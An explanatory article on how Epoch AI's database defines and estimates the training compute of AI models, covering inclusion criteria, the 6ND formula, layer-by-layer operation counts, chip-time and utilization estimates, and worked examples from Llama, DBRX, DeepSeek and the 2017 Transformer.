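# How Epoch AI estimates the training compute of notable AI models

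## What the database records and what it counts as training compute

Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that collects data on the development of artificial intelligence. One of its databases covers machine learning models from 1950 to the present. Where the evidence allows, it gives each model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers use training compute to measure how fast the field is scaling up, and some laws use it to decide which models need closer oversight. On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Records*, the documentation page that defines the database's fields, listed 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) had a figure for training compute.

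Developers report some of the figures, and Epoch's staff estimate the others. Both kinds depend on conventions about what counts as an operation and where a model's training begins and ends.

### Parameters, tokens, passes and operations

Most of the models in the database are neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words, and Meta trained Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens.

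Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the network takes in data, performs multiplications and additions in each layer, and produces a prediction, such as the next token in a sentence. The backward pass starts from the error in that prediction and goes through the layers in reverse, calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

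A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In a forward pass, each connection in the network takes about two FLOP, one to multiply an incoming value by a parameter and one to add the result to a running total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass requires about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, because each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another for the error passed to the previous layer, and each is about as large as the layer's forward pass. The two passes together therefore take three times as many FLOP as the forward pass alone, or six FLOP per parameter per token for an ordinary language model.

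OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", gives a simple worked example. ResNet, an image-recognition network, performs 11.4 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image in a forward pass. Multiplying that by 2 for the two operations in each pair, by 3 for the forward and backward passes together, by 1.2 million training images, and by the 128 times the network went through them all gives about 10^19 FLOP.

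FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Older papers often use a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day. This equals 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 10^20. Training ResNet took about 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI named three drivers of progress in AI (better algorithms, more data and more compute) and argued that the first two are hard to measure while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It also argued for counting the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of the largest data centre, because this number was most likely to track how capable the best models are. Knowing the training compute also helps readers compare methods, because without it they can't tell whether one model outperforms another because of a better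 method or because it used more compute.

Training compute is a poor guide to a model's importance, though. Today's language models are based on the original transformer, a 2017 design, but by OpenAI's figures its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than ResNet's.

### From fifteen systems to 3,731

"AI and Compute", by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, used a dataset of only about 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to the Go-playing programs of 2017. Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where a paper gave enough detail and otherwise estimated compute from the chips used and their running time. They confirmed most results with the papers' authors and aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and was doubling every 3.4 months.

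Epoch's database began as the dataset for a follow-up to OpenAI's analysis, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). In it, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues applied the same two methods to 123 "milestone" systems dating back to 1952. They estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, much slower than OpenAI had found. Another researcher, Alex Lyzhov, had added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 in 2020 took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

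These results conflict less than they seem to. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the years OpenAI had covered, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The studies differed mainly in which models and years they included. Any growth rate calculated from the database also depends on that selection, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that their sample leaned towards academic publications, English-language work and models the compilers considered notable.

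The collection has since grown a great deal. When Epoch AI launched its data hub in June 2024, it had over 800 notable models and over 180 large-scale ones. The full count stood at 3,545 on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and at 3,731 by late November. The recent totals are not comparable with the 2024 ones because they include every model on file. Epoch AI widened the documentation from notable models to all models in July 2025, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that the extra entries include models its staff came across while studying other topics, such as algorithmic progress or AI for biology.

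Coverage varies by field and period. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, most of them found in textbooks and reviews. Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated web search and staff who follow the field. It aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but obscure ones can take months.

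The 2022 trend line starts at about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in the 1950s, and the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An error of a factor of two is invisible on a graph that spans these 22 orders of magnitude, but it becomes a real problem when determining whether a particular model is above or below a legal threshold.

### Notable, frontier and large-scale models

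To enter the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation, a component that learns, and an actual training run. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies even though no paper of its own describes it. A theoretical treatise on the same kind of system does not, since nobody trained anything. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets at least one of these criteria:

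- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- over one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark (a standard test);
- historical significance of an equivalent level;
- equal notability on some other ground, at the discretion of Epoch's staff.

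A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast, whose developers had compared it with rival forecasts on a weather database rather than on a standard benchmark. The discretionary criterion covers cases such as a model that is unusually cheap for its quality but not the best at anything.

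Two of these thresholds change over time. The cost threshold rises once the most expensive model passes $100 million, so a $1 million training run that was notable in 2020 may not be notable now. The citation threshold used to be 1,000, as given in the older *Epoch Database Guide*, and the database's front page still gave that figure in November 2026. Comparing counts of notable models from different years is therefore unreliable.

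Two further subsets depend on compute alone. Frontier models are those that ranked near the top by training compute on the day of their release. Epoch AI set the cutoff at the top ten in July 2026 and had changed it to the top five by November. Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) introduced this list in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, with 81 confirmed entries and another 86 that might qualify but lacked the details needed to confirm it. They chose to track models at this scale, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to train, because American and European rules had begun to use compute thresholds. More models pass this fixed threshold every year as budgets grow, whereas the frontier label always applies to only a few.

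| Group | Criterion | Models on 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Documented, learned, actually trained | 3,731 |
| With a training compute figure | Reported or estimated | 1,429 |
| Notable | At least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Possibly large-scale | Known or suspected to reach 10^23 FLOP | 521 |
| Frontier | Top five by training compute at release | 138 |

When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute. The database therefore records leading efforts, and its average will overstate the training compute of a typical model.

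### What goes into the figure

Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines a model's training compute as the total used for everything that produced its final parameters. This includes pre-training, the first and largest phase, which uses general data, and later phases that shape the model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning. It also includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that the developer used as a starting point or component, even if someone else trained it. The database has a separate column for the compute used in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Epoch treats a phase as fine-tuning when the developers describe it that way or when it clearly starts from a pretrained model.

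Because a model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, even a lightly fine-tuned model can have a very large total. If a small company spends a few days adapting Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that Epoch lists at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the adapted model's total is also at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although Meta paid for nearly all of it. That total is a sensible measure of the compute behind the model's abilities, but a badly misleading measure of what the small company did. The fine-tuning column is the one to use for that, though only 260 models have an entry there, while 709 name a base model. Adding up totals across the database would count a base model's pre-training again for every model derived from it. Epoch AI avoids this in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP by leaving out variants and fine-tunes of models already listed.

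Unlike the compute field, the training time field in the downloaded data leaves out the time spent on a base model that had already been published. Dividing compute by hours for a fine-tuned model can therefore give a higher speed than the chips actually reached.

Epoch AI counts a fused multiply-add, a single chip instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two FLOP. Chip manufacturers do the same when they state peak speeds, so estimates from architecture and estimates from hardware are on the same scale. Epoch tested several software tools that measure a network's operations and found that three of them, fvcore, ptflops and pthflops, seemed to count the instruction as one. Some papers also report multiply-adds without converting them. Comparing such a figure with one of Epoch's without doubling it first understates the model's compute by half.

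Epoch counts each operation as one FLOP, regardless of numerical precision. Computers can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16 bits with fewer digits, and chips process the shorter format much faster. In a sample of the hardware used for published models, Epoch found that the average peak speed in 2021 was 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit, nearly six times as fast. For some older models, the relevant arithmetic used whole numbers, and Epoch records those integer operations without adjustment.

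Equal figures therefore need not mean equal hardware or equal cost. A laboratory that moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training could log several times as many FLOP on the same chips in the same number of days. Training in 16 bits was rare before 2019, so part of the growth in recorded compute since then comes from cheaper operations rather than more chips or longer training. The headline figure does not correct for this difference, but a careful user could, because Epoch classifies models by number format. It does this with a language model that made errors on 4% of a 192-model test set.

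Developers usually train many versions of a model to settle choices such as the number of layers, but Sevilla and colleagues recorded only the run that produced the final version. They left out trial runs because researchers seldom report the compute used in experiments, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains in a footnote, and requiring it would leave most of the column empty. The recorded figure is therefore a lower bound on the compute used to develop a model, and nobody outside the company can say how far it falls below the total. Two models with the same figure may have had very different numbers of failed attempts. A trend in final runs matches the trend in total research compute only if the ratio between the two stays constant, which the database cannot show.

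It is not always obvious what counts as training compute. Neural Architecture Search trains thousands of small networks to find a good design. In its 2018 estimate, OpenAI counted all 12,800 of them, reasonably treating the search itself as the system.

### Which evidence comes first

If a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI enters that number. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. If it can't do that, it estimates compute from the type and number of chips and how long they ran. It ranks this method lower because it usually requires a guess at utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. When a developer has disclosed too little for either calculation, Epoch uses indirect evidence, such as the model's benchmark scores, press reports or remarks about cost. Uncertainty tends to increase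 with each step down this ranking, and Epoch gives each entry a confidence label to reflect it.

The order is a preference, not a strict rule. For Llama 2-70B, about which Meta disclosed nearly everything, the notes in Epoch AI's *Records* contain two estimates, 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from counting operations, a gap of 9%. The entry lists both methods as its basis.

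## Estimating compute from parameters and training data

Counting operations requires no information about chips or running time. For an ordinary language model, the count comes down to one formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) derives this formula for the transformer.

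### Where the six comes from

The six is the two FLOP of the forward pass plus the four of the backward pass. For a parameter w that connects an input x to an output y, the chip performs them in three steps:

1. In the forward pass, it multiplies x by w and adds the result to the running total for y (2 FLOP).
2. In the backward pass, it multiplies the error at y by w and adds the result to the error at x, which the previous layer needs (2 FLOP).
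3. Also in the backward pass, it multiplies the error at y by x and adds the result to a running total of how w should change (2 FLOP).

*MoRE* (2026), a paper on a newer model design, uses the same split of two, two and two.

Updating a parameter takes a few more operations, but this happens only once per batch. In the largest training runs a batch holds millions of tokens, so the update adds negligible compute per token. Epoch AI's older guide lists two exceptions to the 2:1 ratio of backward to forward compute, neither of which applies to large language models. With very small batches, the backward pass can take three times as much compute as the forward pass. If most of the computation is in the first layer, the two passes take about the same amount, because there is no earlier layer to pass an error back to.

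D counts every token processed, so text that goes through training twice counts twice. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) writes D as U × (1 + R), where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of extra passes through them.

The formula leaves out one sizeable piece of arithmetic. In its attention step, a transformer compares each token with others in its context, the stretch of text it handles at once. These comparisons use no parameters, so N does not reflect them. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that they add 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token to the forward pass, where width is the number of values that represent each token. In a transformer of standard proportions, the comparisons increase the forward pass's compute by a fraction equal to the context length divided by 12 times the width. Kaplan and colleagues mostly studied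 models for which this fraction was small, so they left the comparisons out of the formula.

### Llama 3.1-405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives both inputs for the company's largest model of that year, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's note on the entry cites both. The match is weak evidence for the formula, though, because Meta may have calculated its figure with the same multiplication.

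A better test is to calculate the compute that the formula leaves out. The model has a width of 16,384, and Meta did most of the training with a context of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds about 4% by Kaplan and colleagues' formula. Meta then trained the model on roughly 800 billion tokens while lengthening the context to 131,072 tokens. At that full length, attention adds two thirds to the compute per token. If those 800 billion tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* seems to imply, they add another 5% for the parameters and at most 3% for attention. In total, pre-training may have taken up to 13% more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

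### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process each token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters in the other experts aren't used for that token, so N in the formula must be the number of active parameters.

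Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* describes a model with 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active. Each token goes to 4 of 16 experts, but the active share is slightly more than a quarter because every token also uses shared layers, such as attention. The model was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI estimates its training compute as 6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion = 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 132 billion parameters would give 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, an overestimate by a factor of 3.7. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of AI training, also uses active parameters instead of total parameters.

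The penalty for using the wrong number has grown as designs have become sparser:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP, from active parameters | FLOP, if all parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 10.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
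| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The last row uses figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the model by its Chinese developer, DeepSeek. The result is only 3% below 10^25 FLOP, a common compute threshold, and it covers only pre-training. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and trained the final model to imitate them. Epoch's definition of training compute includes post-training, so the full total could easily be above 10^25 FLOP, but the formula can't establish whether it is.

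### Counting layer by layer

Some papers describe a network's architecture without giving its parameter count, and some networks are not transformers. In these cases, Epoch adds up the FLOP in the forward pass layer by layer, then multiplies the total by three and by the number of examples processed, as OpenAI did for ResNet. The table shows the main formulas from Epoch AI's older guide, with small terms left out and the letters changed to avoid confusion with N and D above.

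| Layer | Parameters | FLOP in a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected: n inputs, m outputs | n × m | 2 × n × m |
| Convolution: f filters of size k × k × c, moved in steps of s over an image of a × b pixels with c channels | f × k² × c | 2 × f × k² × c × a × b / s² |
| LSTM (a layer that processes a sequence step by step): n inputs, m outputs | 4 × (n + m) × m | 8 × (n + m) × m |
| Word embedding: v tokens in the vocabulary, width w | v × w | 0 |
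| Attention: h heads, input width w, key size k, head output size u, final output size m, sequence length L | h × (w × (2k + u) + u × m) | 2h × (w × (2k + u) + L × (k + u) + u × m) |

In the fully connected and LSTM rows, the number of FLOP is exactly twice the number of parameters, which is why the short formula works. The word embedding is a lookup table that converts each token into a list of numbers, so its parameters require no arithmetic.

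Counting two FLOP per parameter gives too low an estimate for convolutional networks, which mostly process images. A convolutional filter is a small grid of parameters that the network applies at every position in the image, so it uses each parameter thousands of times per image. In the guide's example, 16 filters of size 5 × 5 × 5 move in steps of two over images of 400 × 400 pixels. These filters have 2,000 parameters but take 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP per image. Two FLOP per parameter would give 4,000, which is 40,000 times too low. Epoch therefore recommends counting two FLOP per connection, which is also correct for convolutions.

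The guide's answer for this example is wrong. It puts the convolution at 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP per image because the calculation squares the image's height and width and omits the filter size, which contradicts the formula in the guide's table. The rest of the network is mainly an LSTM that takes 1.3 × 10^9 FLOP per image. The table's formula gives a total training compute of about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, about 700 times less than the guide's 7.9 × 10^18. The network is hypothetical, so no database entry depends on it. But the table in Epoch AI's current documentation now has the faulty formula, and anyone who uses it for a real convolutional network could be off by a similar factor.

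### The 2017 Transformer, recalculated

Epoch's main worked example is the larger of the two translation models in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. The model has six encoder layers, which process the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which produce the translation. Each encoder-decoder pair contains three attention blocks and two fully connected blocks. A final output layer scores every token in the vocabulary. Epoch assumes an average sentence length of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

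Each attention block has 16 heads, which make their comparisons in parallel. Epoch AI enters 64 as the input width of each head. According to Vaswani and colleagues, though, each head receives the token's full 1,024 values and projects them down to 64. The example uses the size after the projection where it needs the size before it. Correcting that one number changes the result as follows:

| FLOP per token in the forward pass | Epoch's example (input width 64) | Corrected (input width 1,024) |
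|---|---|---|
| One attention block | 2.6 million | 8.5 million |
| One fully connected block | 17 million | 17 million |
| All 18 attention and 12 fully connected blocks | 250 million | 354 million |
| Output layer | 61 million | 61 million |
| Whole forward pass | 310 million | 415 million |
| **Training total** (× 3 × 25,000 tokens × 300,000 steps) | **6.97 × 10^18** | **9.3 × 10^18** |

The corrected compute total is a third higher. The mistake is easy to miss because Epoch's page also calculates the model's parameter count from the same inputs and gets 210 million, close to the 213 million that Vaswani and colleagues report. The two figures agree by coincidence, because two errors cancel. The wrong input width leaves out about 53 million attention parameters. The example also counts three separate vocabulary-sized matrices, two for the embeddings and one for the output layer, with 92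 million parameters in all, but Vaswani and colleagues used a single shared matrix. With their actual vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, that matrix has 38 million parameters, so the example counts 54 million too many. The errors don't cancel in the compute total, because embeddings require no arithmetic. With both corrected, the parameter count is 214 million.

The short formula gives 6 × 213 million parameters × 7.5 billion tokens = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, within 3% of the corrected layer-by-layer count. The token count, D, includes only about 25,000 tokens per batch, although each batch held about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. Source tokens pass through only the encoder and target tokens through only the decoder, so one source token and one target token together use the whole network once. Counting all 50,000 would double the estimate.

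Vaswani and colleagues published a figure of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, two and a half times the corrected count. They multiplied eight chips by 3.5 days and by an assumed speed of 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If the corrected count is right, the chips averaged about 3.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 41% of that speed, which would be normal for a training run. Their figure is therefore probably too high. OpenAI's 2018 figure for the same design, 0.089 petaflop/s-days, equals 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. These published estimates differ by a factor of three, even though the model is one of the best documented.

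### Where the formula goes wrong

For most language models, the arithmetic that 6ND leaves out makes little difference to the estimate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, compares the formula with a full layer-by-layer count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the formula's result.

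Errors are larger for narrow models with long contexts, because attention's share of compute grows with the ratio of context length to model width. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026), attention accounts for 25–47% of the compute in training runs with a context of 4,096 tokens. That calculation includes every pair of tokens, but a model that predicts the next token only has to compare each token with earlier ones, which halves the compute for attention. Models that fill in hidden words using the text on both sides do require every pair. For the smallest of these in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), attention reaches about 30% of total compute.

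*Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of very deep networks, includes an extreme case, a model with 75.5 million parameters and 63 layers but a width of only 256. A detailed count gives 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP for its 1.5 billion training tokens, while 6ND gives 6.8 × 10^17, just over half as much.

At very long contexts, attention can use far more compute than the rest of the model. *Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025) estimates that, for the same amount of data, training a 5-million-parameter model on sequences of a million tokens takes about as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on sequences of 57,000 tokens. Correcting for this is becoming harder because developers have started to replace standard attention with versions that need less compute. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two that compress the context before comparing tokens, so the standard attention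 term would overstate the compute they use.

For small models, it also matters which parameters are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of N, while the Chinchilla paper included them. In Llama 3.1-405B, an embedding matrix makes up about 0.5% of the parameters, so the choice hardly matters, but in the 75.5-million-parameter model above, embeddings make up a third.

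The number of tokens, D, is usually a bigger problem than the arithmetic, since any error in D causes a proportional error in the estimate. A common mistake is to use the size of the dataset instead of the number of tokens processed. Chinchilla's training run used its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but only 13% of its computer code, so the size of the files on disk would be a poor guide to D. *Compute-intensive models*, a published table of database entries with their notes, lists a dataset size of 4.9 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4. According to its note, this is an estimate of unique words, based on secondhand reports that the model processed 13 trillion tokens and was trained on its text twice. Using 4.9 trillion as D would make the compute estimate 2.7 times too low.

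Developers can also be vague about how much data they used. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes three stages of pre-training that used "over 30 trillion", "about 5T" and "hundreds of billions" of tokens. The sum is usable, but an estimate based on the first stage alone would be about 15% too low. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, *Compute-intensive models* notes that the last trillion of its 9 trillion training tokens may have been new data or a partial second pass. This affects the size of the dataset but not the compute, which is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP either way.

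The weakest token counts are those converted from other units. For ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Epoch's staff relied on an unconfirmed report that the company had about 500 terabytes of data and used around 10% of it. They converted the resulting 50 terabytes into 8.35 trillion tokens, at 167 million tokens per gigabyte. Multiplying that by a rumoured 500 billion parameters and by 6 FLOP per parameter per token gave 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If ByteDance used 20% of its data instead, the estimate would double.

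Images, audio and video make both N and D harder to determine. A model may process images in a separate network with its own parameters and training data, which a count of text tokens leaves out. Developers may also freeze part of the model while training the rest. When Meta experimented with adding image input to Llama 3, it trained an image encoder and some connecting layers but left the language model's parameters unchanged. Training skips the third step described above for frozen parameters, so each takes at most four FLOP per token, and 6ND would overstate their compute by at least half. Epoch's staff believe that images took a much smaller share of GPT-4's training compute than text, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to confirm this.

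## Estimating compute from chips, time and utilization

A developer that keeps a model's size and training data secret may still say which chips it used and for how long. The hardware method turns that information into an estimate:

Training compute = chip-time × peak speed × utilization

Chip-time is the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran, so 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days. Peak speed is the maximum speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilization is the share of that speed the run achieves.

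Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that a version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. The V100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia with a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, or 125 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × (125 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

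The chip type and the chip-days came from OpenAI. The number format and the utilization are Epoch's assumptions.

### Filling in missing inputs

If a developer doesn't name its chips, Epoch guesses from the institution and the year. For example, Google usually trains on its own chips, TPUs, so Epoch assumes that year's TPU generation. Without such a clue, Epoch's 2022 guide recommends using the average peak speed of the hardware in that year's papers, and includes a table of averages from 35 publications.

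That table's 16-bit average for both 2019 and 2020 is 420 teraFLOP/s, yet the V100 peaks at 125 and its 2020 successor, the A100, at 312. The average probably includes boards that carry several TPU chips each. Using it for a run on V100s would overestimate the compute by a factor of more than three.

Data sheets also list several peak speeds for the same chip. Some of Nvidia's figures for the A100 assume sparsity, meaning the chip can skip zeros among the parameters. The guide treats those figures as relevant only to running a finished model, not to training one.

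The number format usually matters more. Epoch assumes 32-bit arithmetic for models from before 2019, and 16-bit for large models from companies, which have engineers to optimize training and a strong reason to save money. For academic models, the guide suggests looking up the default settings of the training software. PyTorch, a widely used framework, began using 16-bit automatically on supported chips in mid-2020. Epoch's staff asked a couple of PhD students, and most had not tried to optimize their runs.

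A chip can have more than one peak speed even within 16-bit arithmetic. The V100 reaches 125 teraFLOP/s only on its tensor cores, which are circuits specialized for multiplying matrices, and using them may require a network whose dimensions are, for example, multiples of 8. For this reason, Epoch chose 30% utilization for ImageGPT instead of something closer to 40%.

MedBERT, a small medical model, was trained on one V100 for one week. Its developers did not report the numerical precision or whether they used tensor cores, which Epoch says could change the estimate by a factor of four. With the same assumptions as for ImageGPT, a V100-week comes to 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and an estimate four times lower would be 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

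Chip-time can be just as uncertain, because developers often disclose how long a project took but not how long the training run lasted. Databricks built DBRX on 3,072 Nvidia H100 chips in three months, including evaluation and safety testing. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. Running all the chips for three months at 40% utilization would come to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3.6 times the 2.6 × 10^24 from operation counting. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) treated their chip-hour figures in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* as accurate to within a factor of three.

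### Utilization

Chips fall short of their peak performance mainly because they spend time waiting. They wait for data from memory, which has not sped up as much as arithmetic. In a large cluster, they also wait for results from one another, and some of the work doesn't divide evenly among them.

Epoch gives 30–50% as the typical utilization for large distributed training runs. When a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch estimates it from comparable models from the same period. An error within that range has a limited effect on the compute estimate. For example, a guess of 40% makes the estimate a third too high if the true figure was 30%, and a fifth too low if it was 50%.

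Most published measurements are in or near the range, but not all:

| Training run | Year | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 25% |
| GShard (Google) | 2020 | 39% |
| Tests by Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft researchers | 2021 | 43–52% |
| LaMDA (Google) | 2022 | 56.5% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 48% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 41–42% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 38–41% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | 56% |
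| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2026 | 18–21% |

The BLOOM figure comes from Cottier and colleagues, the other figures up to 2022 from Epoch's guide, and the two for 2024 from notes in the database. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports a measured average of 558 teraFLOP/s per H100. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% utilization for steady running on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Assuming 40% for that run would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.2. The B300's listed peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s is more than twice the H100's, but at 21% each chip delivered about 470 teraFLOP/s, less than the H100s in *Deep Ignorance*.

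These percentages are only roughly comparable, because researchers disagree about which operations to count. The Beam figure uses six FLOP per active parameter per token and leaves out attention, which would have added about 2%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes attention, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it counts 5.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, 20% more than six per parameter. Counting this way would make the calculated utilization 20% higher for the same run on the same chips.

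To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. The chips perform these extra operations, but operation counting and the Beam figure both exclude them. A utilization that included them would make the hardware estimate higher than the operation count, even if every other input were correct.

The peak speed also has to be the one used to calculate the utilization. *Deep Ignorance* gives a second utilization of 70%, relative to 794.5 teraFLOP/s, an estimate of the fastest an H100 can multiply matrices in practice. Multiplying 70% by the data-sheet peak would overstate the compute by a quarter.

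### Training in 8 and 4 bits

On recent Nvidia data-centre chips, 8-bit arithmetic has twice the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Developers have started to train large models partly in 8 bits, and the usual utilization range is a poor guide for these models.

Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth in 8-bit precision on 32,000 GPUs and achieved 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU. If these GPUs were H100s, that is 39% of their 16-bit peak, which looks like ordinary utilization, but only 20% of their 8-bit peak. An estimator who knew that Meta had used 8-bit training and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would get about twice the true figure.

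Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic raises actual training speed by less than it raises the chip's peak speed. In *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with consumer graphics cards, the switch made training about 50% faster for sufficiently large models. If the chip's peak speed doubles, a 50% gain means utilization falls by a quarter.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses 4-bit precision but calculates utilization by dividing the achieved speed by the 16-bit peak, so the result can exceed 100%. This is a valid measure of training speed, but it would be meaningless if paired with a 4-bit peak. When a developer reports the achieved speed in FLOP/s, as Meta did, the estimator can avoid this problem by multiplying that speed by chip-time.

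### Checking the hardware method against operation counting

For its 2022 guide, Epoch calculated training compute both ways for a few models. The two results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7, which is good evidence that neither formula has a large systematic error. It is weaker evidence about the database as a whole, because these models are unusually well documented, and the hardware method matters most for models that aren't.

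The two estimates for Llama 2-70B differ by only 9%, and Epoch AI lists a figure between them, 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta reported 1,720,320 A100-hours for this model, which would be 1.93 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed. Epoch assumed 40% utilization, which gives a hardware estimate of 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 30% would have given 5.8 × 10^23, and 50% would have given 9.7 × 10^23, so the two estimates agree partly because 40% was a good guess. Since Meta also published the parameter and token counts, the calculation is more informative in reverse. Dividing the operation count from those figures, 8.4 × 10^23, by 1.93 × 10^24 implies a utilization of 43%.

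The two estimates for Nemotron-4 340B seem to match even better, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP from operation counting and 1.9 × 10^25 from hardware. Nvidia reported the number of chips (6,144 H100s) and the utilization (41–42%), but not how long training took. Epoch's staff worked that out from the size of each batch and the time it took. In the longest stage, each batch held 2,304 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 9.4 million tokens, and took 8 seconds. At that rate, 9 trillion tokens take 89 days.

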